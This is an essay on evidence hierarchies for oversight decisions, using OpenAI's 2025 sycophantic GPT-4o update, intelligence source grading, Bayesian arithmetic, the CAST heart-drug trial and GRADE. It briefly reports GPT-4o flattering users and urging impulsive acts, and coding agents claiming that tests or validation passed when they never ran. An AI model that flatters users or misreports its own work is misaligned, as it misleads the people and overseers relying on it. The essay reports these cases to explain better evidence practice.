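# Evidence hierarchies for governance decisions: when observation and testing should outrank inference

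## What an evidence hierarchy is and why anyone ranks evidence

An evidence hierarchy is a rule that ranks kinds of evidence from strongest to weakest. People who must decide with incomplete information use it to choose which evidence to believe when two pieces conflict, and to identify evidence too weak to act on. The best-known hierarchies are in medicine, where a Canadian task force published the first in 1979. They usually put randomised trials, which assign treatments by chance, near the top and expert opinion at the bottom. According to Blunt (2015), in *Hierarchies of Evidence in Evidence-Based Medicine*, the World Health Organization and health agencies in Britain, Australia and the United States have adopted such hierarchies. Intelligence services have their own grading system, and a programmer has written an evidence ranking for AI agents that produce software.

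Overseeing AI systems raises the same problem. A company about to release a model may have good test scores, an uneasy employee and a customer complaint, and somebody has to decide how much weight to give each. Ranking the evidence can keep rumour out of that decision, but it can also exclude a true warning that nobody has had time to check.

### Six ranks in the oversight of one system

One evidence hierarchy for AI oversight ranks observed reality first, followed by independently verified evidence, testing, external sources, inference and speculation. A single episode provides examples of nearly all six. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. Its *Expanding on what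 we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what staff had known beforehand.

1. Observed reality is what a system does in actual use. OpenAI monitored the released model for two days, and by the Sunday its staff could see that the model was behaving badly.
2. Independently verified evidence is a finding that someone with no part in producing it has checked. OpenAI's account mentions no such check. An outside laboratory could have supplied one by putting the same questions to the updated model and getting the same fawning answers.
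3. Testing means trials that someone sets up in order to learn how the system behaves. Before the release OpenAI ran automated evaluations, and then an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model while the company tracked their ratings and usage. Both looked good.
4. External sources are reports from outside the organisation that it has not checked. Users complained that GPT-4o had become obsequious, as the article *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts.
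5. Inference is a conclusion that someone draws from other facts without testing the conclusion itself. OpenAI reasoned afterwards that a new training signal, built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had helped to weaken the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check.
6. Speculation is a possibility for which nobody yet has evidence specific to the case. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". Applied to an update that no one had yet tried, that worry was speculation.

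The order looks sensible at the two ends. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the matter, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Misconduct seen by even a fraction of them is harder to dispute than a theory of how training might go wrong.

The evidence that mattered most before the release is harder to rank. OpenAI has experienced model designers spend time with each new model, in sessions that the staff call "vibe checks", and some of these testers had indicated that the update felt slightly off. Their evidence could belong in the first rank because they had watched the model at work, or in the third because they had done so during testing, before the release. But they reported only an impression, without measuring or naming the problem, which suggests the fifth or sixth rank.

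### Three questions in one list

The testers' report has no obvious place because the six labels describe three different things. "Observed", "testing", "inference" and "speculation" describe how someone obtained a claim, "independently verified" describes whether anyone checked it, and "external" describes who is making it. These can combine in any way. For example, a customer is an external source who may have seen the fault firsthand, and a company's own test may have gone unchecked. *Label Speculation as Inferred or Unknown*, joshka's rule for AI agents that review code, avoids this confusion by labeling only how someone obtained a claim. The agent marks each claim as observed, inferred, assumed or unknown, and does not rank sources.

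awesome-copilot's *Evidence ladder* (2026) is a fuller list for such agents. The awesome-copilot repository, on the code-sharing site GitHub, is a public collection of instructions and skills for AI coding assistants. Soucoup (2026), who works at Microsoft, reported in March that it had more than 600 contributed resources. A developer with the username alsoleg89 added the ladder in August, as part of a skill for mapping the evidence behind a conclusion. Crosley, in *The Evidence Gate*, describes the fault that makes such rules necessary, which is that a coding agent infers that the tests should pass and reports this as if it had observed them passing. The documentation for *Doubt*, alsoleg89's own tool for drawing evidence maps, describes a similar failure. In two runs, a coding agent without network access could not fetch the program that was meant to validate its work, but both final answers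 claimed that the validation had taken place.

The ladder's classes, from top to bottom, are direct current observation, authoritative primary source, independent corroboration, explicit inference, weak proxy and unsupported assertion. The ladder clearly resembles the six ranks, but it places official documents above independent corroboration. That makes sense when the question is what a programming interface should accept, but much less sense when the document is a company's statement that its own model is safe. The ladder also puts tests that measure the exact thing in question in the first class, and a test that "does not exercise the exact claim" in the fifth, below inference. By that standard, OpenAI's good results in April 2025 were weak proxies, because none of its pre-release evaluations tracked sycophancy.

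The ladder begins with a warning that a higher class of evidence can still be stale, irrelevant or too broad. An agent using it must therefore find the exact sentence or output it relies on, ask whether this entails the claim or merely shares its subject, check the date, and establish whether the evidence is independent or copied from another source. These checks have limits. According to *Doubt*'s documentation, a valid map proves that a reader can trace the reasoning, not that the conclusion is true. Even tracing is harder than it looks. When the developer first ran the tool's quotation check on his own showcase example, all five excerpts were paraphrases that did not appear in the cited pages.

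Intelligence officers have long answered two of the three questions separately. The British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division devised their system, known as the Admiralty code, during the Second World War, and NATO still uses a version of it. An officer gives each report a letter for the source and a number for the content. In the 2003 NATO standard, which Dragos reproduces, A means a tried and trusted source, E means one that has proved unworthy of any confidence, and F means one that nobody has used before. For the content, 1 means that other sources confirm it, 5 that it is improbable, and 6 that there is no basis for judging its truth. The officer must assess source and content independently, so a usually reliable source can produce one report rated B2 and another rated B6.

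This matters for new warnings. If an employee who has never raised a concern before describes a kind of fault that no one has seen, the report would get an F6, which means that neither the source's reliability nor the report's accuracy can be judged. A single ranking would put the same report near the bottom, next to guesses that someone has examined and found baseless. The testers at OpenAI might have earned something like a B6, because they had a good record but their message was too vague to grade.

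The code has weaknesses too. A report that conflicts with the established pattern gets a 4 or a 5, so a true report of sudden change starts with a bad grade. Officers also struggle to keep the two scales separate. They mostly assign matching grades, A with 1 or B with 2, and tend to treat the source's standing as a clue to whether the content is true. Readers have trouble with the grades as well. In 1975, Samet had US Army captains compare graded reports by two different methods, and the two answers did not clearly agree in a third of cases. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) studied 74 intelligence analysts and 175 people outside the profession, partly to see whether ratings become less stable when a good letter comes with a bad number.

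A British system related to the code shows how easily one scale can mix separate questions. *The National Intelligence Model (5x5x5)*, from the UK tax authority HMRC, describes a letter for the source, a number for the content and a third code for who may see the report. Yet its content scale runs from what is known to be true, through what the source knows personally, to what the source does not know personally but others corroborate. The scale therefore mixes how someone obtained the information with whether anyone confirmed it.

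### Why rank at all

The oldest reason for ranking evidence is that some methods leave less room for error. Suppose doctors compare patients who chose a drug with patients who refused it. If the first group was healthier to begin with, the drug will look better than it is, even if every doctor is honest and careful. Assigning the drug by chance removes that source of error. In a 1963 handbook that Blunt discusses, Campbell and Stanley checked research designs against twelve possible sources of invalidity and found the fewest in true experiments. But they refused to turn their tables into a ranking, and warned readers against "speciously convenient tables".

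A second reason to rank evidence is to restrain the people who decide. Someone who wants a particular answer can nearly always find a flaw in the study that points the other way, but this is harder if the ranking is set before the results come in. Evidence-based medicine, the movement that spread hierarchies among doctors from the 1990s, targeted the senior clinician whose word settled what worked. Its early advocates held that anyone could ask such a clinician for the trial evidence. A ranking offers less protection when the inconvenient evidence ranks low, because a manager with a launch date can cite the ranking as a respectable reason to ignore an uneasy employee.

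Agencies also want consistency. Two committees with the same evidence should reach the same view, and a committee should treat this year's application as it treated last year's. A shared ranking helps with both, but Blunt describes a drawback. Experienced reviewers felt bound to equate study design with quality, and could not give credit for other signs of quality, such as an effect that grows with the dose.

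Ranking evidence also saves time, which matters because a doctor between two appointments cannot appraise a whole literature. In 2011 Howick and colleagues presented the ranking of Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine as a heuristic for quickly finding what is likely to be the best evidence. This is probably the most defensible account of what a hierarchy is, because it requires the ranking to be right only most of the time, though it leaves open how often the ranking is right. Blunt looked for evidence that using hierarchies improves patient care, found it weak, and concluded that medicine should stop relying on them until better evidence exists.

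Blunt's objections are strongest against reading a ranking as a claim that all evidence from randomised trials is high-quality, since a trial can be small or badly run. Most of his criticism doesn't undermine the more modest reading, that evidence from a randomised trial is probably better than evidence from an observational study, which compares people as they are without assigning a treatment. But he complains that this reading gives a doctor very little guidance.

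### Three uses of the same ranking

A ranking of evidence doesn't specify how to use it, and much of the disagreement over hierarchies is about this. One use is a strict ranking, in which a single piece of higher-ranked evidence overrides any amount of lower-ranked evidence. For example, if tests rank above engineers' judgment, a passed test outweighs the concerns of any number of engineers.

An admission rule goes further by excluding evidence below a set rank from the decision. Later editions of the movement's main textbook, *Evidence-Based Medicine*, included such a rule: check the abstract to see whether the study is randomised, and "if it isn't we can bin it". Blunt points out that the first edition was milder, accepting evidence from non-randomised studies when an effect was too large to be a plausible false positive. A strict ranking and an admission rule differ when strong evidence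 is missing. Under a strict ranking, the engineers' worries count as long as no one has run a test. An admission rule set at "testing" always excludes them, so a decision-maker with no test results has no evidence to use.

The third use is weighting: every item of evidence counts, and the stronger ones count for more.

OpenAI's decision in April 2025 came close to a strict ranking, though the company had no written rule requiring one. Its staff considered whether to hold back an update with good evaluations and A/B results solely because of some testers' subjective remarks, and decided to launch. Willison (2025) thought the company's biggest mistake was ranking automated evaluations and A/B tests above the vibe checks. OpenAI agrees that launching was "the wrong call". It has since moved to weighting, with a commitment to consider both kinds of evidence in each approval and to block a launch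 on qualitative signals even when the A/B tests look good.

One failure is weak support for that change. OpenAI does not say how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless. If they usually feel uneasy, their unease in April was little evidence of a problem, and the new policy will delay many good releases. To weight such evidence properly, one needs to know how much more often it appears when something is wrong than when nothing is.

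### A worked example

Statisticians measure this with the likelihood ratio: how many times likelier a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. A ratio of 3 makes the claim more believable, a ratio of 1 changes nothing, and a ratio below 1 counts against it. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, the chance that a claim is true set against the chance that it is false. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability, then comes down to multiplication:

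odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio

Suppose one in ten systems of a certain type has a serious fault. The prior probability that a new one has such a fault (the probability before any evidence about that particular system) is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Three staff members then independently report that something is wrong, though none of them can prove it. Each report is three times as likely if the fault is real than if it is not, so the odds become 1/9 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 3, or 3 to 1. Three reports that most hierarchies would place near the bottom have raised the probability of a fault to 75%.

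The company then runs a test that a sound system always passes and a faulty one passes half the time. The system passes. A pass is half as likely with a fault as without one, so the likelihood ratio is 1/2 and the odds of a fault fall from 3 to 1.5, a probability of 60%. Under a strict ranking, the company would record only the pass, and the odds would be 1/9 × 1/2 = 1/18, a probability of about 5.3%.

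Everything so far assumes that the three reports are independent. If all three employees heard the same rumour from the same colleague, their reports count as only one. The ratio of 3 then applies once, the odds after the test are 1/9 × 3 × 1/2 = 1/6, and the probability is about 14%. To avoid counting the same report more than once, the Admiralty code reserves its top grade for content that certainly comes from a different source than the information already on file.

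| Evidence counted | Probability of a fault |
|---|---|
| None beyond the prior | 10% |
| Three independent reports | 75% |
| Three independent reports and the pass | 60% |
| Three reports from one source, and the pass | 14% |
| The pass alone, as under a strict ranking | 5% |

The example supports staff reports less strongly than it may seem to. With a good test, one that a faulty system passes only one time in twenty, the pass would have cut the 75% to 13%, and ignoring the reports, as a strict ranking does, would have mattered much less. The ratio of 3 for each report is also an assumption, and with a ratio of 1.5 the result after the original test is 16% instead of 60%. A careful analyst would ask how many other employees had worked with the system and noticed nothing, because that is also evidence.

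A rank also hides the fact that one result of a test can be much stronger evidence than the other. In the example, a sound system never fails the test, so a single failure would prove the fault, whatever anybody had reported, while a pass only halves the odds of a fault. Any hierarchy of methods would rank both results the same because they come from the same method.

OpenAI's A/B test may have been weaker still. If sycophantic and sound models do equally well on a test, a good result has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the estimate. OpenAI notes that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers, so a sycophantic model might even have been more likely than a sound one to please the people who tried it. In that case, their approval was weak evidence that the model was sycophantic. Nobody has published the figures needed to calculate the likelihood ratio.

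### From a probability to a decision

The company can't decide what to do from these percentages alone. It also needs to know how bad each of its two possible mistakes would be. It could act on a danger that doesn't exist, for instance by withdrawing a sound system (a false alarm), or fail to act on a real one (a miss).

Let p be the probability of a fault, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. If the company acts, it pays F whenever there is no fault, an average cost of (1 − p) × F. If it waits, it pays M whenever there is one, an average of p × M. Acting is cheaper when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to

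p > F / (F + M)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, the probability of harm above which acting is better, on average, than waiting. The threshold is 1/21, or a little under 5%, if a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad.

At a threshold of 1/21, about 4.8%, every probability in the table is high enough to justify action. A decision-maker who used a strict ranking and calculated the probability would still withdraw the system after the pass, but only narrowly. In practice, someone who looks only at the pass is likely to write down "passed" and treat the probability as zero. With a different threshold, the choice of method can change the decision. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, about 9%. The company should then act at 60%, and also at the 14% that remains if the reports share a source, but using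 the strict ranking's 5.3%, it would carry on. The two methods lead to different decisions whenever a miss is between two-thirds and 18 times as bad as a false alarm, which covers many ordinary decisions.

The threshold also depends on which action is being considered, so evidence far too weak to justify withdrawing a product can be enough to justify a week's delay for a closer look. The delay might cost a tenth as much as the withdrawal. If it would be just as likely to catch the fault, the ratio of costs rises from 20 to 200 and the threshold falls to about 0.5%.

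Whether to act on evidence is therefore a separate question from how good the evidence is, and weaker evidence can justify action when stronger evidence does not. A company that puts the chance of a fault at only 5.3% should withdraw the system if a miss would do 20 times as much harm as a false alarm. If it puts the chance at 60%, but withdrawal would do twice as much harm as the fault, it should leave the system running, because withdrawal is then justified only if the chance of a fault is above 67%.

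## The heart-rhythm drug trial: why medicine put testing above inference

The first hierarchy of medical evidence grew out of a decision about check-ups. In September 1976 the deputy health ministers of Canada's ten provinces set up a task force to decide which regular examinations would protect people's health. Its members spent about two years developing a method for weighing evidence. Their first report, *The periodic health examination* (1979), reviewed 78 conditions and advised doctors to replace the general annual check-up with specific measures for each age group.

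The task force sorted the evidence for each measure into levels:

| Level | Evidence that a measure works |
|---|---|
| I | At least one properly randomised trial |
| II-1 | Well-designed cohort or case-control studies, preferably from more than one centre |
| II-2 | Comparisons between times or places; dramatic results without a control group |
| III | Expert opinion, clinical experience, descriptive studies and the verdicts of expert committees |

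Cohort studies, which follow groups of people over time, and case-control studies, which compare people with and without a disease, are observational. The levels also included dramatic results, so some treatments needed no trial. A later version of the levels, in *Periodic health examination, 1999 update* (1999), gives penicillin in the 1940s as an example.

The level of evidence determined how strongly the task force recommended a measure. The GRADE Working Group, in *Systems for grading the quality of evidence and the strength of recommendations* (2004), called this approach "too simple", partly because it left open whether a small, poorly designed trial should count as level I.

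The levels also had no place for mechanistic reasoning, which means inferring an effect from how a thing seems to work without testing the effect itself. Blunt points out that they left out physiological and pharmacological studies altogether. If a doctor chose a prescription by reasoning from how the heart works, that reasoning would count as level III evidence at most, as expert opinion.

David Sackett, a clinical epidemiologist at McMaster University who served on the task force, adapted the idea for doctors who read medical journals. In 1981 he anonymously published a ranking of study designs that put randomised trials first, followed by cohort studies, case-control studies and case series, which describe patients without a comparison group. In 1986 he published levels of evidence for recommendations on drugs against blood clots, and tied them to grades from A to C. To reach the top level,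 a randomised trial now also had to be large, with clear-cut results and a low risk of error. A randomised trial with none of these other qualities dropped to level II. Blunt notes that Sackett didn't explain how to classify a trial with only some of them.

Sackett went on to help found evidence-based medicine, but the movement mostly did not start from his levels. In a later paper, *The Pyramid Schema*, Blunt found no hierarchy in key early texts of the movement, nor any explicit reference to the earlier hierarchies, although Sackett had helped produce almost all of those. The movement first offered doctors a checklist that included whether a study was randomised, and its first hierarchy came out in 1995. A founding article by Sackett and colleagues, *Evidence based medicine* (1996), states that the movement is "not restricted to randomised trials". Wayne Jonas, a researcher in complementary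 medicine, cited that article as the source for a pyramid of evidence he printed in 2001, but the article contains no hierarchy. Also in 2001, Gordon Guyatt and colleagues made the ranking of evidence one of the movement's two basic principles.

The early texts focused more on how doctors chose treatments. Sackett and Rosenberg, in *The Need for Evidence-Based Medicine* (1995), recall that doctors once thought understanding the disease process was enough. In the 1980s, doctors often treated irregular heartbeats on that basis.

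### The case for the drugs

After a heart attack, some patients have extra heartbeats that begin too early, in the heart's lower chambers. Many of these patients feel nothing. The cardiologist James Maloney (1989) explains in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* that studies over the previous decade had found that patients with more of these beats were more likely to die, even allowing for how well their hearts pumped. Two new drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the beats, so it seemed that they would save lives.

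There was good evidence for both premises, but nobody had tested the conclusion. A pilot study that began in 1982 gave 500 patients one of four drugs or a placebo, to see whether the drugs could safely suppress the beats. It was too small to show any effect on deaths. *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, by Pratt and Moye, reports that the manufacturers' data on more than 3,000 patients had shown no sign of the harm that followed.

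The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved both drugs for life-threatening arrhythmias, and for milder ones that caused symptoms if the doctor judged the benefit worth the risk. Many doctors went beyond those approvals and used the drugs to suppress harmless early beats. Maloney writes that the manufacturers marketed the drugs vigorously, with advertisements in medical journals that played down the danger of making a patient's rhythm worse. The manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of the two by April 1989. That figure covers every use, so it doesn't show how many people were taking the drugs only because of the inference about early beats.

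### The trial

The US government's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute began enrolling patients in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) in 1987. Veeva's registry entry, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, lists a planned enrolment of 4,400 patients at 27 centres. Patients had to have had a heart attack and show at least six early beats an hour on a portable recorder, with mild symptoms or none.

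The trial had two stages. Doctors first gave each patient one or more of three drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine), knowing which they were giving, to find one that suppressed the beats. Only patients who responded went on to the second stage, where they were randomly assigned the active drug or a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. A drug had already suppressed the beats in everyone in this comparison, so if the drugs didn't save lives, failure to suppress the beats couldn't be the reason. The selection may also have made the drugs look safer than they were, because patients who did badly in the first stage never reached the comparison.

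The investigators planned to test only whether the drugs helped, using a one-sided statistical test. The independent board that monitored the data met in March 1987 and asked for a stricter standard of proof, so that using a one-sided test wouldn't make a benefit easier to claim.

By 30 March 1989 the trial had recruited 2,309 patients, and 1,727 of them had responded to a drug and entered the second stage. The CAST Investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results for encainide and flecainide after an average of ten months:

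| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 730 | 725 | |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) | 2.5 (1.6 to 4.5) |
| Deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) | 3.6 (1.7 to 8.5) |

The monitoring board saw the death counts on 11 April and was surprised to find that the drugs appeared to be killing people. The investigators stopped giving both drugs before the end of the month. The institute told the public at once, more than three months before the paper came out. Doctors were angry, because frightened patients were calling them and they knew only what the newspapers had reported. But the institute's officials thought that informing doctors first would have taken several months, and that more people might have died in the meantime. They acted on early figures, which independent statisticians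 had checked but no journal had reviewed.

In the final count, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo, as Journal Watch reported in *Final report CAST study* (1991). After a year, 90% of the patients on the drugs were alive, compared with 95% of those on placebo, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010).

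Those percentages help explain why doctors had not noticed the harm. A doctor with 20 such patients would expect one death within a year without the drugs and two with them, and a death after a heart attack is not surprising. Doctors had little else to notice, because fainting, heart failure and other non-fatal problems were about equally common in both groups, and the patients' heart recordings looked better than before. The six-rank hierarchy for AI oversight places observed reality above testing, but here observation in ordinary use did not reveal that the drugs more than doubled the death rate, because nobody could see what would have happened to the same patients without them.

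The number of people the drugs killed outside the trial is disputed. In his book *Deadly Medicine*, Thomas Moore claimed that antiarrhythmic drugs had killed more than 50,000 people in two years. In *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide*, Anderson, Pratt and colleagues compared drug sales with US death rates from coronary disease and concluded that even 6,000 extra deaths a year would have shown up as a departure from the trend. The rate was 126 per 100,000 in 1985, before flecainide arrived, 110 in 1988, when sales were near their peak, and 103 in 1990, after doctors had largely stopped using the drugs this way. This comparison between times is the kind of evidence that the Canadian task force put at level II-2, and it depends on correctly predicting what the death rate would have been without the drugs. It is still better evidence than multiplying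 the trial's death rate by 200,000 users, because many of those users were not like the patients in the trial.

### Where the reasoning went wrong

Early beats predicted death, and the drugs suppressed those beats. The mistake was to conclude that suppressing the beats would prevent the deaths. The beats may be only a sign of heart damage, so that suppressing them leaves the damage in place. Or they may contribute to some deaths, while the drugs cause more deaths in another way.

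Maloney suggested that such a drug might turn harmless early beats into a fatal rhythm, or leave the heart more vulnerable during another heart attack. The trial couldn't distinguish between these explanations, though its final results fit the second to some extent. Eleven patients on the drugs died of shock after a new heart attack, against three on placebo. The investigators wrote in 1991 that they still didn't know how the drugs had killed people. Some evidence also suggested that the early beats were the wrong target. Beta blockers, an older type of heart drug, improved survival in similar patients, apparently not by suppressing the beats.

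Moricizine, the third drug, had shown no clear excess of deaths by April 1989, so the investigators continued testing it in a second trial, CAST-II. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports that CAST-II also ended early, after excess deaths in the first two weeks of treatment. All three drugs had therefore failed to save lives by suppressing the beats. However, Maloney puts them in the same class, so their failure is weaker evidence about the beats themselves than if three unrelated drugs had failed.

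A trial can show that a treatment does harm before anybody knows why. This is its main advantage over mechanistic reasoning, which works only if every step is right. Suppose a doctor is 95% sure that the beats predict death, 95% sure that the drugs suppress them and 50% sure that suppressing them prevents deaths. If the three steps are independent, the doctor should be about 45% confident in the whole argument, even if most of it rests on excellent data. A doctor impressed by the two strong steps can easily overlook the weak one.

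But the trial would not have happened without the inference. Martin Mellish drew the first known evidence pyramid in the winter of 1996–97 for a medical students' course in Brooklyn. He told Blunt that he put laboratory work and expert opinion at the base because they suggest the questions that better studies then answer. On that view, doctors were right to take the theory about early beats seriously. Their mistake was to prescribe drugs so widely based on it before anyone had tested it.

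Doctors can also apply a trial's results too broadly. The investigators said in 1989 that they didn't know whether their results applied to other kinds of patients. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026), doctors have since extended the results, without direct evidence, to people with several other heart conditions, including thickened heart muscle and stable coronary disease. The review accepts the warning against flecainide for patients like those in the trial. It objects to the wider use on grounds of external validity, which is whether a result holds outside the setting in which researchers obtained it. A doctor who applies CAST to a very different patient is again relying on inference, even though the evidence came from a randomised trial.

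### How often trials and observational studies disagree

One disastrous inference is not enough to justify a general ranking. CAST also provides little evidence about the middle of the Canadian levels, where the choice is between a randomised trial and a good observational study. Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical research, compared the two directly in a methodology review, *Healthcare outcomes assessed with observational study designs compared with those assessed in randomized trials* (Anglemyer, Horvath and Bero, 2014; updated by Toews and colleagues, 2024).

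The reviewers collected earlier reviews that had estimated the same effects from both kinds of study, and calculated the ratio between the two estimates. A ratio of 1 means the estimates agree. In 2014, the average ratio across 14 reviews was 1.08, with a 95% interval from 0.96 to 1.22. The 2024 update drew on 34 reviews and found the same average, with a narrower interval of 1.01 to 1.15. The two kinds of study therefore give estimates that differ by about 8% on average, though the true average difference could be close to zero.

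This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to discard all non-randomised studies. But it doesn't mean that a single observational study is likely to be within 8% of the trial result. Suppose observational studies give twice the trial estimate on five questions and half of it on another five. The errors cancel, and the average ratio (using the geometric mean, which suits ratios) is exactly 1, even though every observational estimate is wrong by a factor of two. One very large error can also barely change the average. If 33 comparisons agreed perfectly and one was out by a factor of 2.5, the size of the increase in deaths in CAST, the average would be only 1.03.

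The comparison has other limits. A ratio shows that two estimates differ, but not which is wrong, and some of the difference may arise because the studies enrolled different patients or used different doses. The comparison also covers only questions that researchers have studied in both ways. Nobody knows how well observational studies do on questions that have no trial, where doctors most need them.

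### Worrall's objection

In *What Evidence in Evidence-Based Medicine?* (2002), John Worrall, a philosopher at the London School of Economics who supervised Blunt's thesis, argues that randomisation does not rule out every confounder, meaning any difference between the groups, apart from the treatment, that affects the result. Many people justify the top rank of randomised trials by saying that it does, even for differences nobody has thought to measure.

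Researchers can deal with known confounders, such as age, without randomising, by matching the groups or adjusting the figures. Randomising can still leave unknown confounders unevenly distributed by chance. If each of 20 independent confounders had a 5% probability of being badly unbalanced, the probability that at least one was badly unbalanced would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With 50 confounders, it would be 92%. Worrall argues that because there is no limit to the number of possible confounders, some serious imbalance may, for all anyone knows, be likely. The groups would even out over endless repetitions of the trial, but researchers usually run a trial only once.

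Worrall accepts that randomisation has one real benefit: it stops doctors from choosing who gets the treatment. His critics can reply that this benefit is bigger than it sounds, because the bias from such choices can be just as large in a study of 100,000 people as in a study of 100, whereas chance imbalances usually shrink as a trial grows.

The groups also don't have to match on every factor. The combined effect of all the imbalances is what could distort the result, and randomisation lets us calculate how large that effect is likely to be. In the preliminary results of CAST, 78 patients died. If the drugs had made no difference, the same 78 people would have died whichever group they were in, and random assignment would have put about 39 of them in each. A split as uneven as the actual one, 56 to 22, would occur in fewer than one in 5,000 random assignments. The calculation doesn't require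 a list of confounders, because chance alone decided which group those patients joined, whatever made them likely to die. The monitoring board looked at the data more than once, which made a striking result more likely to occur by chance, but hardly enough to explain this one.

We can't do a similar calculation for an observational study, because we don't know how strongly the doctors' choices were related to the patients' chances of survival. I think this reply successfully defends large trials.

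The reply is much weaker for small trials. If only eight patients had died, a split at least as uneven as six to two would occur by chance 29% of the time, so the same threefold difference in deaths would be almost worthless as evidence. The calculation also covers only errors due to chance, not those introduced later, such as when patients drop out. Under the Canadian levels of 1979, the large and small trials would both count as level I if properly randomised, whereas Sackett's levels of 1986 would put them at different levels.

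## GRADE: how medicine now rates a whole body of evidence

Most guideline writers now use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). Reviewers gather all the studies on a question and rate how far they can trust the combined answer. Randomised trials still start above observational studies, but reviewers can then lower the rating for particular faults or raise it for particular strengths, so a large trial and a small one no longer have to share a level. More than 100 organisations have said publicly that they rely on GRADE, according to *On the Meaning of Medical Evidence Hierarchies* (Jerkert, 2021).

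### Why the fixed levels needed revising

The GRADE Working Group began by examining six prominent grading systems already in use, including those of the US Preventive Services Task Force, the American College of Chest Physicians and Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine. Twelve assessors scored each system on twelve criteria, such as how clear it was and how often it required subjective decisions. *Systems for grading the quality of evidence and the strength of recommendations* reports that they found important shortcomings in all six. Only the Oxford system suited all four kinds of question they considered: whether a treatment works, whether it does harm, how accurate a diagnostic test is and how a disease is likely to progress.

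In its abstract, the group reports low reproducibility for all six systems, meaning that two people grading the same evidence would often get different answers. This was the assessors' opinion, which they had not tested by grading any evidence. Most were unsure, though half thought the Australian system unlikely to give reproducible results, and about a third thought the Oxford and chest physicians' systems probably did. The assessors also agreed poorly about the merits of the six systems, and most had helped to develop one of them.

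In the discussions that followed, the group decided to judge the quality of the evidence separately from the balance of benefits and harms, whereas the Canadian levels of 1979 had led directly from good evidence to a strong recommendation. It also removed systematic reviews, which collect and analyse all the studies on a question, from the ranking. A careful review may find only poor studies, or none at all, so the existence of a review is a poor guide to the quality of the evidence.

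The Oxford centre, or OCEBM, disagreed on that point when it revised its own levels in 2011. For treatments, it put systematic reviews of randomised trials first. But it accepted much of the criticism of early hierarchies. Always placing trials above observational studies was too simple, because an observational study sometimes gives the best evidence, and even an anecdote can occasionally settle a question. Most hierarchies also covered only treatment and prevention, but a doctor who wants to know how common a disease is in the area needs a current local survey rather than a trial. The 2011 levels therefore rank evidence separately for each type of question, including rare harms, common harms and screening.

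OCEBM kept to five levels so that a doctor could use them in a few minutes, which means they will sometimes mislead. In OCEBM's own example, a doctor finds a systematic review that favours a treatment and stops searching. But the review missed some relevant studies and came from a possibly biased organisation, and a large recent trial indicates that the treatment has no benefit or may even do harm. Ten or twenty levels might catch some of these errors, but nobody could use them at the bedside, and there would still be exceptions. OCEBM instead told doctors to use common sense, while admitting that all hierarchies encourage people to stop using their judgement. It thought GRADE was more accurate but slower, and of limited use where nobody had done a systematic review.

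### From a question to a starting level

Reviewers begin by writing down the patients, the treatment, the alternative and the outcomes (Guyatt 2025, *Core GRADE 1*). For example, they might ask whether corticosteroids reduce deaths among people with pneumonia, compared with no corticosteroids. They rate the evidence for each outcome separately, because the same trials can be reliable on one and unreliable on another. A doctor who knows which treatment a patient received may misjudge how much pain the patient is in, but is unlikely to be wrong about whether the patient is alive. Cochrane, which has adopted GRADE, presents the results in a "summary of findings" table with a row for each important outcome, up to seven.

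The rating applies to a specific claim. Under *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), reviewers can rate their certainty that a treatment has any effect, or that its effect is large enough to matter. To rate the second claim, they need the minimal important difference, the smallest change that patients would consider important.

Evidence from randomised trials starts at high certainty and evidence from observational studies at low. Observational studies start lower because of confounding that remains even after researchers adjust for the differences they know about. Evidence from a series of patients who all received the treatment also starts at low, but nearly always drops to very low because there is no comparison group.

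GRADE makes an exception for harms that almost never occur without the treatment. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. Within 30 days, 0.85 per 1,000 had a perforated bowel. Bowels hardly ever perforate on their own in a given month, so the rate without colonoscopy is practically zero, and the study gives high-certainty evidence without a control group. Doctors prescribing encainide and flecainide could not identify the drugs' harm this way, because heart patients often die even without taking any drug.

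Reviewers word their conclusions to match the final rating. If certainty is high, they write that a treatment has an important benefit; if moderate, that it likely has one; and if low, that it may have one. If certainty is very low, they write that they are very uncertain whether it has one.

### Five reasons to rate down

Reviewers can lower the rating by one level, or sometimes two, for each of five problems. One is risk of bias, which covers faults in how researchers designed or ran the studies. For example, doctors could foresee which group the next patient would join, or many patients dropped out. Reviewers sort the studies into low and high risk. If the high-risk studies carry more than 55% to 65% of the statistical weight in the combined result, depending on the cut-off, reviewers normally keep all the studies and lower the rating.

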